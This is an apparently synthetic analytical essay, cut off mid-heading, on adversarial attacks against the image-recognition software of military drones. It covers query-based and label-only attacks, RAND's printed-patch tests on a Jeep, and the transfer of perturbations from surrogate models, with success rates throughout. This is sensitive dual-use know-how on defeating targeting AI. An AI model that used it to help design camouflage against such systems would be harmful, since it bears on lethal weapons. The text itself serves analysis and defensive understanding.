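# Attacking Military AI Models Without Queries or Feedback

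## What the attacker cannot see

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make an AI model misread its input. Armies are interested in such attacks because drones now carry software that detects trucks and tanks in video, and a vehicle that the software misidentifies or misses may survive. Researchers have published on adversarial attacks for more than a decade, but they mostly attacked models that they could run themselves or query as often as they liked. An army facing an enemy's drone usually can't do either.

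In 2026, Russian trucks with zebra stripes appeared on the roads of occupied Ukraine, where Ukrainian drones attack supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. The experts quoted in *Zebra Trucks*, an article by Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, think the stripes are an attempt to confuse the drones' image recognition. The truck crews have never seen the software, do not know which pictures its developers trained it on, and cannot test their paint on the model. When a drone flies past without striking, the crew can only guess why.

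By convention the attacker is whoever tries to make the model err, so the truck crew is the attacker here even though the drone is hunting the truck. The side that built or flies the drone is the model owner. The model on board, which the crew hopes to fool, is the target model. (The drone's own target is the truck, an unfortunate clash of vocabulary.)

### From camera frame to strike

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers to explain in detail how such drones work. It breaks automatic target recognition into three steps. The software detects anything of interest in the scene, classifies it as, for example, a vehicle, person or building, and then tracks it by updating its position as new frames come in. A neural network usually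 does the first two steps. Engineers train it on labelled pictures, and for each new frame it returns regions of the picture, each with a label and a score that roughly measures confidence.

The Ukrainian defence ministry says the software puts a tracking marker on a target once it recognises the target as valid (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system*, 2026). The drone can then steer by its own camera. This matters most in the terminal phase, the last several hundred metres, where drones hold their lock and finish the strike under heavy jamming, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine is training AI to hunt Russian targets*.

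The stage at which a person decides varies from system to system. With a module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the pilot spots a truck in the zoomed video and flips a switch. One algorithm then follows the truck, another flies the drone, and a separate neural network keeps redrawing the truck's outline. The ZIR kit's software detects infantry, trucks or tanks without help and locks on from about a kilometre away. The US-made Hornet seems to fall between these two, since its operator reportedly picks an object that AI may already have flagged, and the drone does the rest. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-innovation initiative, told RFE/RL that a human authorises every strike.

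Other systems leave less to the operator. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes a Russian drone, flown in groups of two to six, that reportedly detects, classifies and selects targets without anyone approving the final strike. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, September 2026) reports that a Swedish drone selected and bombed a target using a map drawn by people. They still had a say in the strike, but earlier, when they drew the map.

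Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that a human can easily recognise the painted stripes as a disguise. If a pilot has already chosen the truck, a classifier's label for it hardly matters. The drone then only has to track the truck, and the machine vision that the Institute for the Study of War describes does this by storing an image of the chosen target, presumably including the stripes. Paint can help more when software searches for targets, because a wrong label can rule out the truck before any person looks at it. This software can be far from the drone. Ukraine's Avengers system, for example, searches video streams from the front and finds about 70% of the enemy equipment in them, according to defence ministry figures from 2025 in UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*.

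### Perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an object or image that someone designs to make a model misread it. A patch is a perturbation that the attacker prints or paints. In the usual notation x is an image, c(x) its correct label and f the model, and the attacker looks for a change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ c(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The bound ε limits the size of the change, normally so that people will not notice it. An attack of this form is untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer will do, and this is all the truck crew needs. A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong answer ŷ, so that f(x + δ) = ŷ. For example, a soldier who sets up a plywood tank wants the model to answer "tank".

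The crew of a real vehicle has little reason to keep its changes within ε unless a human operator is also watching, but it must deal with distortions that don't affect laboratory images. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists viewing distance, angle, lighting and the limits of the camera among these. Researchers have still made physical attacks work, for instance with black and white stickers that mislead a road-sign classifier and printed spectacle frames that defeat face recognition.

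An attacker with full knowledge of the target model, including its parameters (the numbers that training has fixed), can calculate δ directly. This is a white-box attack. Its simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L).

Here L measures how wrong the model's answer is. Its gradient ∇L gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that makes the answer worse, and the attacker moves each pixel by ε in that direction. A computer can do this calculation easily, but only with the model's parameters. Other perturbations don't need a calculation. They make the input out of distribution, meaning unlike the model's training examples, so that the output becomes unreliable. Humphreys thinks the stripes work this way.

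### Attacking by query

An attacker who lacks the model's parameters can still make substantial progress by trial and error. A query is an input that the attacker sends to the target model to see its output. The attacker submits an image, reads the label or score that comes back, adjusts the image and submits it again. If the model returns scores, the attacker can measure how small changes to the image affect the score for the correct label, and with enough measurements can estimate the gradient.

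Attacks can also work with labels alone. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) describe the general form of these label-only attacks in *Adversarial Markov Games*. The attacker commonly starts from an image that already gets the wrong label, such as a picture of something else, and moves it towards the original while checking that the label stays wrong. The result looks much like the original but lies just across the decision boundary, the border between inputs that get different labels. Every step relies on this yes-or-no check, which they write the attacker can run "as long as the model responds".

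Label-only attacks now need far fewer queries than they used to. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, using only its top label and changing no pixel by more than 5% of its range. They fooled the model on 55% of test images with 50 queries per image, 66% with 100, and 97.5% with 1,000. Half of the successful attacks in the 1,000-query run took 36 queries or fewer. HopSkipJump, an older label-only method, fooled the model on 20.5% of images with 1,000 queries. Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labelling services, including Google's and Baidu's, and report needing only 10 to 20 queries.

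Budgets of this size are realistic for an attacker on the internet. *NIST*, slightly more conservative than Liu and colleagues, estimates that recent techniques typically need under 1,000 queries. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) puts the practical limit on paid services at a few hundred to under a few thousand. Targeted attacks can need far more. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers, Suya, Suri and colleagues set a limit of 100,000 queries when they compared targeted methods.

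Liu and colleagues take their first guess at a direction of change from the statistics of the image itself, and that guess is already much better than random noise. But they have to query the target model to learn how far to go in that direction before the label flips. They also have to query it again for each new image, whereas a single coat of paint on a truck has to work in every frame and from every angle.

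### Two handicaps

In the laboratory, an attacker uses each answer from the model to guide the design and to check whether the current version works. The truck crew can do neither, and the two problems have different remedies.

The attacker cannot query the target model while designing the pattern, so it has to make a no-query attack. It can design the pattern against a surrogate model that it owns and hope for transfer, meaning that the pattern also fools the target. It can also do captured-system testing, which means recovering an enemy weapon and examining or running it to learn how it works and what defeats it. A small advantage of a no-query attack is that it avoids defences that watch for the similar successive queries other attacks tend to send, so the model's owner gets no warning from them.

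Once the truck is on the road, the attacker also lacks outcome feedback, which is information about whether the attack changed what the target model did. Suppose a drone passes the striped truck and hits nothing. The paint may have worked, but the operator may have wanted a different vehicle, or the software may have missed the truck for another reason. If Avengers finds about 70% of equipment, it misses about 30%, and the vehicles it misses may have no special paint. Lock-on can also fail by itself. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle, then veered off at the last minute and struck a pile of debris. If that vehicle had carried a new pattern, its crew would have had good reason to credit the paint.

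A hit is also hard to interpret, because the classifier may have failed to recognize the truck and a human operator may have picked it out anyway. Armies use battle damage assessment to estimate what a strike did from imagery, signals and other reports. But it is mostly a tool for the side that fired, and the condition of a truck is weak evidence of which label the software gave it.

An attacker can lack query access or feedback without lacking both. An army that has captured a working drone could run thousands of queries on it and still get no feedback on how its trucks fare on the road. A malware author may be unable to query the victim's detection software but may soon find out whether the program ran.

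### Where the wartime attacker fits

Suya and colleagues sorted 164 published attacks by what the attacker has to work with. Their main division is whether the attacker can query the target model before sending the final input. If the attacker can, the next division is how detailed the feedback is. The other two divisions are how much the pictures the attacker already holds (auxiliary data) overlap with the target model's training data, and whether there are enough of them to train a decent model.

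| Axis | Values in the taxonomy | The truck crew's army |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | None; interactive | None, unless it captures a working copy |
| Feedback per query | Top label; scores for the top few labels; all scores | Does not arise |
| Overlap with the training data | None; partial; complete | Probably partial |
| Quantity of data | Insufficient; sufficient | Probably sufficient |

The last two entries are a judgement. An army can photograph its own trucks but does not have the enemy's drone footage of them, so complete overlap is unlikely. Zero overlap is also unlikely, because CSIS found that Ukrainian engineers rely on open-source vision models and that ZIR trained its software on open-source data. The overlap probably shrinks over time, since Ukraine adds new battlefield data daily to train its models.

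Little published research covers an attacker in this position. Suya and colleagues found many no-query attacks, but most assume that the attacker's training data completely overlap the target's, often because the attacker uses a public model trained on matching data. They found no attacks published up to 2023 for attackers with plenty of data that overlap only partly or not at all, although they expect this situation to be common in practice. Published success rates thus mostly apply to attackers who know more than the truck crew's army does. The taxonomy also ends when the attacker sends the final input, so it doesn't cover outcome feedback.

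NIST defines a black-box attacker as one who can query the model but knows little or nothing about its insides. That term fits no better for a wartime attacker, who cannot query the model and may know a fair amount about the kind of software the enemy uses.

Some people think an attacker with so little information cannot mount a practical attack. Others think a substitute model supplies enough of the missing information, and others that crude changes of appearance require no model. They disagree about whether captured weapons give the attacker a model to test, what an attacker can learn from strikes and misses, how many observations it takes to know that an attack works, and whether keeping the model secret protects its owner.

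## The view that missing information makes these attacks impractical

The fullest case for this view comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (December 2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US military systems than the thousands of papers on adversarial attacks written by 2020 imply. They argue that the attacker needs to know a great deal about the model, has few workable ways of getting a perturbation in front of the sensor, and can often hide objects more cheaply without attacking the model.

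### RAND's argument

Zhang and colleagues consider a hypothetical case in the near future. US forces are looking for one valuable enemy asset with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. Analysts have time to review only a small share of the feeds, so AI models search them, a fusion system combines the models' findings, and people check the positive detections. The enemy attacks the models to make them miss the asset. It could also swamp the analysts with decoys, but Zhang and colleagues leave that for later work.

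The attacker first has to deliver its perturbation. In many published attacks the researcher edits the image file, which here would mean breaking into the American network. An intruder with that access could do much more damage than altering a few pixels, so Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker must change something physical, such as the paint on a vehicle. The attacker then can't control the camera's distance or angle, and a pattern that fools the camera doesn't affect the radar.

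The attacker also needs information about the model, and Zhang and colleagues expect it to start with reconnaissance on the architecture, parameters and training data. To make up for whatever it can't learn, it has to collect and label images and train a surrogate model itself.

The point about simpler methods goes back to Gilmer and colleagues, who argued in 2018 that many papers on adversarial examples ignore them. In the standard example, a carefully computed sticker on a stop sign might fool a car's sign detector, but covering the sign with a bag would also work.

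Zhang and colleagues compared a sophisticated attack with simple ones only for speech. The software they tested named the right speaker for 82% of Mandarin recordings on average. An adversarial attack that adds barely audible noise reduced this to 70%, ordinary static to 56%, and a lower sampling rate to 32%. The comparison is a little unfair to the adversarial attack, because its noise had been computed against a different kind of model, one that transcribes speech. They also note that attacks on speech models were improving quickly, and that a newer method, built using only queries, had worked through a loudspeaker and microphone.

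### The Jeep in the desert

For cameras, the team tested delivery with a Jeep Wrangler on a remote property in the California desert. A professional drone photographer filmed the Jeep driving around, with and without printed patches in the scene, from heights of 0 to 400 feet (about 120 metres). *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the same experiment in more technical detail. The photographer shot 22 video sequences, most of them at 400 feet. The sun was bright, and dust and trees sometimes hid part of the Jeep.

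The team used three versions of Faster R-CNN, a common object detector, and trained each on a different set of overhead pictures. The xView set consists of satellite images, Cars Overhead with Context consists of images taken from aircraft, and the third set holds RAND's own drone pictures of a Humvee in the desert. With these sets the team hoped to cover the Jeep at the different sizes it would have in the footage. (Hartnett and colleagues count a fourth version, without the extra training, which scored about zero even on clean overhead pictures.)

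They first attacked digitally, with full access to each detector. They computed a small and a large patch for each one and pasted them into its test images. As a control, they pasted in patches of random pixels. The table gives mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when a detector finds and labels objects correctly and falls when it makes false detections.

| What was in the image | xView detector | Cars Overhead detector | Humvee detector |
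|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Large random patch | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Small adversarial patch | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Large adversarial patch | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Zhang and colleagues summarise this as a fall to nearly zero for all three detectors. The fall means little for the xView detector, which scored 0.05 to begin with. The Humvee detector's precision collapsed, but its recall, the share of real vehicles it finds, only fell from 0.77 to 0.73. So the large patch mostly added false detections, whereas the attacker in RAND's own scenario wants the model to overlook the vehicle.

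The team then printed patches up to four feet (1.2 metres) square, fixed some to the Jeep and laid others along its route. Without a patch, the three detectors drew a box around the Jeep in most frames, although none of them had a "Jeep" category and the xView detector often called it a building. Zhang and colleagues found that when a patch was present, at about 100 feet (30 metres), the detectors drew two boxes on the Jeep instead of one. Above that height, the effect disappeared because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

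Hartnett and colleagues judge the same footage more harshly. They could not find a frame in which a patch worked as intended, meaning that it attracted false detections and suppressed real ones nearby. A Jeep split into two boxes does not meet that standard, which may explain why the two accounts differ. According to both accounts, no patch made the Jeep disappear.

They also looked for the cause. The patches still attracted false detections when photographed close up with a phone, and digital patches worked when pasted into the desert footage, so the problem probably arose somewhere between the digital file and the drone's camera. Hartnett and colleagues mainly suspect scale. In a purely digital test, shrinking the patch or the picture to 89.5% of its size eliminated the effect. The xView patch was 160 pixels wide, and each pixel in a satellite image covers 30 centimetres of ground, so at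 that scale the patch was 48 metres wide. The printed version was about forty times smaller.

Zhang and colleagues write that an attacker would plausibly have to print or paint patches at least the size of football fields, which rules out using them on moving vehicles. But they are considering a surveillance aircraft at 25,000 feet and up to 250 kilometres away, whereas the truck crew faces a small drone that flies close to the truck.

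### One correct detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues add a calculation for moving vehicles. Suppose that a patch did fit on a vehicle and fooled the detector in 99% of frames. At 30 frames a second, the detector would still be right in 30 × 0.01 = 0.3 frames per second, or once every 3.3 seconds on average. They think this is enough for a clever algorithm to build an accurate track of the vehicle. In general, if the video has r frames a second and the patch works in a share p of them, the average gap between correct detections is

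1 / (r(1 − p)).

The figure assumes that errors in different frames are uncorrelated, according to an endnote. If they are, the vehicle's chance of staying undetected for T seconds is p raised to the power rT. When p is 99%, that chance is about 5% for ten seconds and practically zero for a minute.

But frames are a thirtieth of a second apart, and neighbouring frames show the same vehicle from almost the same distance and angle, in the same light. If the patch works in one, it will probably work in the next. To see how much this matters, suppose that the detector is still right in 1% of frames, but that successes and failures come in runs of a fixed length, each independent of the others.

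| Length of a run | Average gap between correct runs | Chance of 10 seconds undetected | Chance of a minute undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame (RAND's assumption) | 3.3 seconds | 5% | About 1 in 70 million |
| One second | 100 seconds | 90% | 55% |
| Five seconds | 500 seconds | 98% | 89% |

The real run length is unknown, but it is very unlikely to be one frame. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, photographed model vehicles with and without a printed decal and measured how far the decal lowered a detector's confidence. Across 21 usable pairs of photographs from seven poses, the average drop was about 0.01 or less in six poses and 0.15 in the seventh. Photographs from the same pose tended to give similar results, and consecutive video frames are more alike than those photographs were.

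This weakens the 3.3-second figure but doesn't help the attacker much. A patch that stops working beyond a certain distance fails continuously while the drone is farther away than that, and an approaching drone flies through the longer distances first. The Jeep footage shows this failure above 100 feet. The 99% figure is also hypothetical, and none of RAND's printed patches came near it.

The other weak point is the "clever" algorithm, which has to distinguish one correct detection in a hundred frames from a false alarm. Hartnett and colleagues' desert frames contained spurious detections in the background, and a tracker that ignores isolated hits to reduce false alarms would ignore isolated correct ones too. Long runs of correct frames would help it, since thirty in a row make an obvious track. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle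 Detection*, recommend that model owners check video for consistency over time, because a patch that works frame by frame may still produce odd jumps between frames. They also mention a 2024 attack by Long and colleagues on tracking software itself, so an attacker may not be limited to single frames.

### What the Jeep attacker knew

The Jeep experiment is RAND's best evidence that camouflage against AI fails in the field, but it can't show that missing information is the reason. Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker complete knowledge of the detectors to test printed patches in the best case for the attacker, and the patches still failed. Hartnett and colleagues also ran every detector on every frame, so some detectors faced patches computed for another one. But because no patch succeeded even against the detector it was computed for, this comparison couldn't show whether missing information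 makes attacks less successful.

A defender of RAND could reply that this strengthens the conclusion, since an attacker who fails with full knowledge will also fail without it. I think that is right for these patches at these distances, but the argument depends on the physical limits of paper, cameras and altitude. If a better patch or a closer camera overcomes those limits, the argument no longer applies, and missing information would have to be enough to stop the attack by itself. It may not be, because in RAND's separate digital test an attacker who knew neither the architecture nor the training data did almost as much damage as one who knew everything.

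The Jeep attacker did lack information about conditions at the test site. The team computed its patches from existing satellite, aircraft and drone pictures, then used them where the light, distances and background were different. For all but one patch, which did no better than the others, the team also skipped the standard step of computing the pattern over many random changes in size, angle and brightness so that it still works in the real world. Hartnett and colleagues list this among their limitations, along with small budgets and a single attack method. They also did not test the small, low-power models that a cheap drone is likely to carry.

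### Patches that worked from higher up

A year earlier, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, had more success with a smaller patch. They put printed sheets of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roofs of real cars and filmed them from a building at 40 metres and a drone at 60 metres, both higher than RAND's 100 feet. Like RAND's attacker, they had full access to the detector, YOLOv3. The patches reduced its average score for the presence of a car to between 20% and 75% of that for the same car without one, depending on the car and the light.

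They had also computed the patches from hundreds of photographs of the street and car park where they later ran the test. This may be why their patches still worked once printed and RAND's didn't, though the two teams also used different detectors and attack methods. If so, the information that mattered was the viewing conditions, which an attacker might learn without seeing the model. The truck crew's army knows its own roads, but it would have to guess the enemy's camera and angle of approach.

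The results from Du and colleagues should be read cautiously for two reasons. First, a car can score lower and still be detected. They counted any score of 0.5 or above as a detection, so a car that scored 0.9 without a patch and kept 75% of that score with one would still count as detected. Second, their outdoor tests compared patched cars only with bare cars, not with cars carrying a random print. In their digital tests, random patterns lowered the score by 29% in the street and 51% in the car park, compared with 71% and 88% for the computed patches. Some of the outdoor effect must therefore come from simply covering part of the roof.

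Du and colleagues also tested patterned strips on the ground around the car. These worked better than roof patches in the digital test of the street scene but worse when the team filmed real cars. An attacker who relied on simulation would have chosen the weaker design and, without feedback on the outcome, would not have discovered the mistake.

Woo and Lee's 2026 study reports new digital tests, but its table of physical results cites Du and colleagues and repeats their figures, with matching frame counts. The study is therefore not a second confirmation of these flights.

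The newest physical data come from Shrestha and colleagues, who studied scale directly. Height matters because it determines how many pixels the pattern fills. A decal s metres wide spans s/g pixels when each pixel covers g metres of ground. At 5.6 centimetres per pixel, a 2-metre decal spans about 36 pixels, and any finer detail blurs away, however finely the attacker printed it. RAND's 100-foot limit so applies only to one patch and one camera, and a sharper camera or a zoom lens would change it.

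In their simulation, a decal seen from almost directly above made a segmentation model (a model that labels every pixel) lose the vehicle in these shares of cases:

| Simulated height | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 19–30 metres | 69% |
| 30–40 metres | 18% |
| 40–50 metres | 7% |
| 50–63 metres | 4% |

Viewing angle had a similar effect. Averaged over all heights, the rate was 29% within 10 degrees of vertical and zero beyond 60 degrees, so the decals would not help hide a vehicle from a drone that approaches at a shallow angle. The decals hardly worked against object detectors, which are closer to what attack drones use. Once Shrestha and colleagues subtracted the effect of an ordinary decal of the same size, none of the four detectors lost more than about 3% of vehicles, including one whose model they had full access to.

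Shrestha and colleagues then printed the decal and photographed it on two die-cast model vehicles, from distances equivalent to heights of up to 49 metres. It failed in all 21 pairs within the range of the simulation. They calculate that the true success rate is probably below 13.3%, which is compatible with the simulated rate of 12.1%. This calculation treats the 21 pairs as independent, as RAND did with video frames. If the seven poses are the independent units instead, the upper limit rises to about 35%. They warn against citing their figure as a limit for full-size vehicles outdoors.

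None of these studies repeats the Jeep experiment at full size with current detectors. Some recent work addresses the problem of scale but doesn't settle it. *VFACamou* (2026) describes wearable camouflage meant to keep working as a drone's distance and angle change, and reports lower detection rates on several detectors. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) presents patterns that suppress person detection and look more like ordinary military camouflage, but explicitly does not claim physical stealth.

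On balance, the newer results support RAND's point about distance. Software such as the ZIR kit can lock on to a target from a kilometre away, so a patch that only works within 30 metres comes too late to prevent the lock. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers those last 30 metres in about a second. The patch could still matter against software that has to recognise the target again during the final approach.

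### Two readings of the RAND study

Smith and Ingram (2025), researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the US, share RAND's scepticism. They write in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that academic attacks on AI often ignore operational conditions and may fail in real situations. They cite RAND for this, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. They add that hacking the system around a model is often more practical than computing a perturbation, if the attacker has access to the system.

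Smith and Ingram differ from RAND on what an intruder would do next. Zhang and colleagues set digital attacks aside because they think an intruder would have more destructive options than tampering with the model's input. Smith and Ingram think intruders have good reasons to attack the AI itself, for example to slow it down, make it less accurate or flood its users with false positives. If they are right, RAND's conclusion about patches is sound but covers only part of the danger to military AI.

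Sukhchain Singh, a retired air marshal of the Indian Air Force, accepts less of this view. *Adversarial AI Concerns in Air Warfare Platforms* (Singh, 2025) reports RAND's finding that such attacks require intimate knowledge of the system, but warns against complacency. Air forces expect to lose aircraft and drones, and when the model runs on board, the enemy may recover it from the wreckage. Several weapons may also share one set of training data, so a single leak could expose all of them. Singh offers no measurements, but the objection concerns the part of RAND's argument that the Jeep experiment never tested. RAND treats the attacker's lack of knowledge as an obstacle, but in a long war the attacker has time to gain that knowledge.

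## The view that a substitute model is enough

An attacker doesn't need to know the enemy's model if its own surrogate model makes the same mistakes, because perturbations then transfer from one to the other. RAND is sceptical about printed patches but not about this claim. Zhang and colleagues concluded from a digital test that an attacker can develop effective attacks without knowing the target model, although they expect the attacker to have trouble building a good surrogate.

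### Why perturbations transfer

Engineers who train truck detectors in different countries all use pictures of trucks and penalise the same errors, so their models tend to rely on similar features, such as wheels, the outline of a cab or the shadow under the body. A perturbation that spoils one of these shared features will fool many models, while one that exploits a quirk of a single network will probably fool only that network and others closely related to it.

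In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) looked for this difference with integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributes to a model's answer. For a picture of an ostrich, an ordinary network gave most weight to feather texture and patches of background. A copy of the network that had gone through adversarial training, meaning that its training pictures included perturbed ones, gave most weight to the bird's head, body and legs. Perturbations from adversarially trained networks also transferred better, and the team thinks this is because other networks rely on heads and legs too. Perturbations from ordinary networks transferred well mainly to related networks, for example from a small version of a design to a larger one. The ostrich is only an illustration, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

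The resemblance between two models can also be expressed as a number. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, compare the gradients of two models on the same picture. If g is the surrogate's gradient and h the target's, their cosine similarity is

s = (g · h) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖).

The similarity s is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. If the attacker changes the picture by a small step of length ε along g, the target's error rises by about ε‖h‖s. An attacker with full access to the target would step along h and raise the error by about ε‖h‖. So s is roughly the fraction of the white-box effect that transfers.

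Even a small s helps the attacker. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers, and a random step in a space that large typically has a similarity of only about 0.003 with any given gradient. A surrogate with s = 0.1 would give the attacker a step with nearly forty times that similarity.

The approximation only holds for small steps. An attacker who takes many steps on one surrogate gradually fits the perturbation to that surrogate's peculiarities, which can make it less effective against other models. Suya and colleagues list the usual remedies: averaging gradients over several steps, randomly varying the picture during the calculation, attacking the features inside the network instead of its final answer, or using several surrogates at once.

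### The attacker's aim as a formula

An attacker who doesn't know the target model has to do well across the models that it might be. Suppose the candidates are f₁ to fₙ, and the attacker gives them probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Let aᵢ(δ) be the share of views, over the likely distances, angles and lighting, in which model fᵢ misreads a truck that carries the perturbation δ. The attacker wants the δ with the highest expected success:

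E(δ) = p₁a₁(δ) + p₂a₂(δ) + … + pₙaₙ(δ).

It can't calculate E because it doesn't have these models, so it averages over its surrogates and hopes they represent the candidates. This can fail if the surrogates include nothing like the real target, or if the search fits δ too closely to the surrogates.

The average also hides risk. The worst case is

W(δ) = the smallest of a₁(δ), …, aₙ(δ).

Most published figures are averages, which can hide a complete failure against one detector. A pattern that always fools nine of ten equally likely detectors and never fools the tenth has an average success rate (E) of 90% and a worst-case rate (W) of 0. If every enemy drone carries the tenth detector, the paint will fool none of them. If the enemy flies drones with software from many makers, as Ukraine does, the results in the field will be closer to the average.

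### RAND's test of attacker knowledge

Zhang and colleagues measured how much less effective an attack becomes with each piece of knowledge the attacker lacks. They trained a simple classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten classes, until it labelled 73% of clean pictures correctly. They attacked it with the fast gradient sign method at five levels of knowledge. When the attacker lacked the classifier's parameters, it had to train a surrogate and rely on attacks built against the surrogate also working on the classifier.

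| What the attacker knew | Fall in accuracy | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, training data and architecture | 65 points | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 63 points | 10% |
| Architecture only | 58 points | 15% |
| Training data only | 57 points | 16% |
| Neither | 55 points | 18% |

The attacker who knew nothing did about 85% as much damage as the one who knew everything. That attack cut the target classifier's accuracy to 18%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. Zhang and colleagues consider 18% low enough to disrupt operations. They repeated this test after heavily blurring the attacker's training pictures, to imitate a side with a different sensor or resolution, and the attack still cut accuracy to 20%.

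This small digital test is weak evidence about drones. The attacker altered every pixel in the image file, which someone painting a vehicle can't do, and RAND's own patches failed on the Jeep even when designed with full knowledge of the model. The classifier only had to name one object in a tiny picture, whereas a drone's detector has to find a truck in a large frame. Two armies' picture collections would also differ by more than blurring.

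The target model was also weak, misclassifying more than a quarter of clean pictures. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on only a third of the data did even worse under the same attack, so a better model might have resisted the transferred attacks for longer. Neighbouring rows differ by only a point or two, which is too little to show whether the training data or the architecture is more important to keep secret. Zhang and colleagues warn that results will vary from case to case, and they recommend that the US Department of Defense run similar studies on the models it uses.

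The choice of attack also matters. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, so it has little chance to overfit the surrogate. Stronger attacks take many steps, and in newer tests the gap between surrogate and target is often much wider than RAND's ten points.

### Larger tests without queries

Awad and colleagues tested transfer from eight small surrogate networks to sixteen larger targets. Half of each group had gone through adversarial training. They computed perturbations for 2,000 photographs on each surrogate, changing no pixel by more than about 6% of its range, and then ran the targets on the altered photographs. The table shows how many photographs the targets still labelled correctly on average, so a low number means a successful attack.

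| Surrogate's training | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Without an attack, the adversarially trained targets label roughly 59% to 69% of such photographs correctly. An adversarially trained surrogate worked better against both kinds of target, so the attacker wouldn't have to guess how the enemy trained its model. If the two kinds are equally likely, choosing the better surrogate lowers the target's expected accuracy from 40.5% to 19.9%. Awad and colleagues point out that model owners who adopt adversarial training as a defence may be giving attackers better surrogates.

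All of these networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The attacker in this test didn't know the target's design or parameters, but it had the same training data.

Korgialas, Lee and colleagues (2026) set a stricter rule in *ARMOR++*. Their targets are deepfake detectors, which judge whether a picture of a face is genuine or AI-generated, and the attacker wants a fake to pass as genuine. For each picture, a pair of AI models chooses and tunes a mixture of five attack methods, using only three surrogates as a guide. The team keeps the version that scores best on the surrogates, then runs the target on it once and never uses the result to revise the picture or pick another. A truck crew is in a similar position, since it has to choose its paint before a drone sees the truck.

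The final fake images fooled the surrogates almost every time. Of the 713 lower-quality fakes, 44.3% fooled one unseen target and 40.8% fooled the other. Of the 693 higher-quality fakes, 32.1% fooled the first and 28.7% the second. Older methods, whose figures appear below, did far worse against the same targets.

The rule bars feedback on each picture, but the method's design could still draw on past results. An earlier version, ARMOR, had already been tested against one of these targets on the same lower-quality set. ARMOR++ then added methods that its designers expected to work better on that kind of network. A truck crew has no earlier results to learn from. ARMOR++ also computes a new perturbation for every picture, while the truck has only one coat of paint.

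Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, come from the French defence company Thales and report much more transfer. (DUMB stands for the ways in which attacker and model owner may differ: dataset source, model architecture and class balance.) They used five deepfake detectors, each in turn as surrogate and as target. Their strongest attack, projected gradient descent, repeats the fast gradient sign step several times within a fixed limit. It had these success rates:

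| | Pictures from the familiar dataset | Pictures from another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate and target are the same model | 99.6% | 65.1% |
| Surrogate and target are different models | 89.8% | 66.7% |

Serrano and colleagues conclude that an attacker can do serious damage without access to the model owner's data. Their test doesn't quite show this, because they trained all five detectors on one dataset and changed only the test pictures, so the surrogate always had the same training data as the target. The right-hand column shows that attacks work less well on unfamiliar pictures, and that having the right model hardly matters there. The attacks may not have caused some of those successes, because the detectors were already less reliable on the second dataset and the success rate counts every picture they misread.

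Both teams attacked deepfake detectors with changes of similar size, so the difference between 90% and 44% may come from the types of network they used. The five detectors that Serrano and colleagues used are all convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Korgialas and colleagues also used convolutional surrogates, but their targets were transformers, which relate distant parts of a picture to each other. If this mismatch explains the difference, an army that guesses the general type of network correctly could do about twice as well as one that guesses wrong.

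Deepfake detectors may also be harder to attack with a substitute model than truck detectors are. They look for faint traces that image generators leave, and different detectors can rely on different traces. Truck detectors can use visible features such as wheels and cabs, so they may have more in common with each other.

### Vehicles, people and unseen detectors

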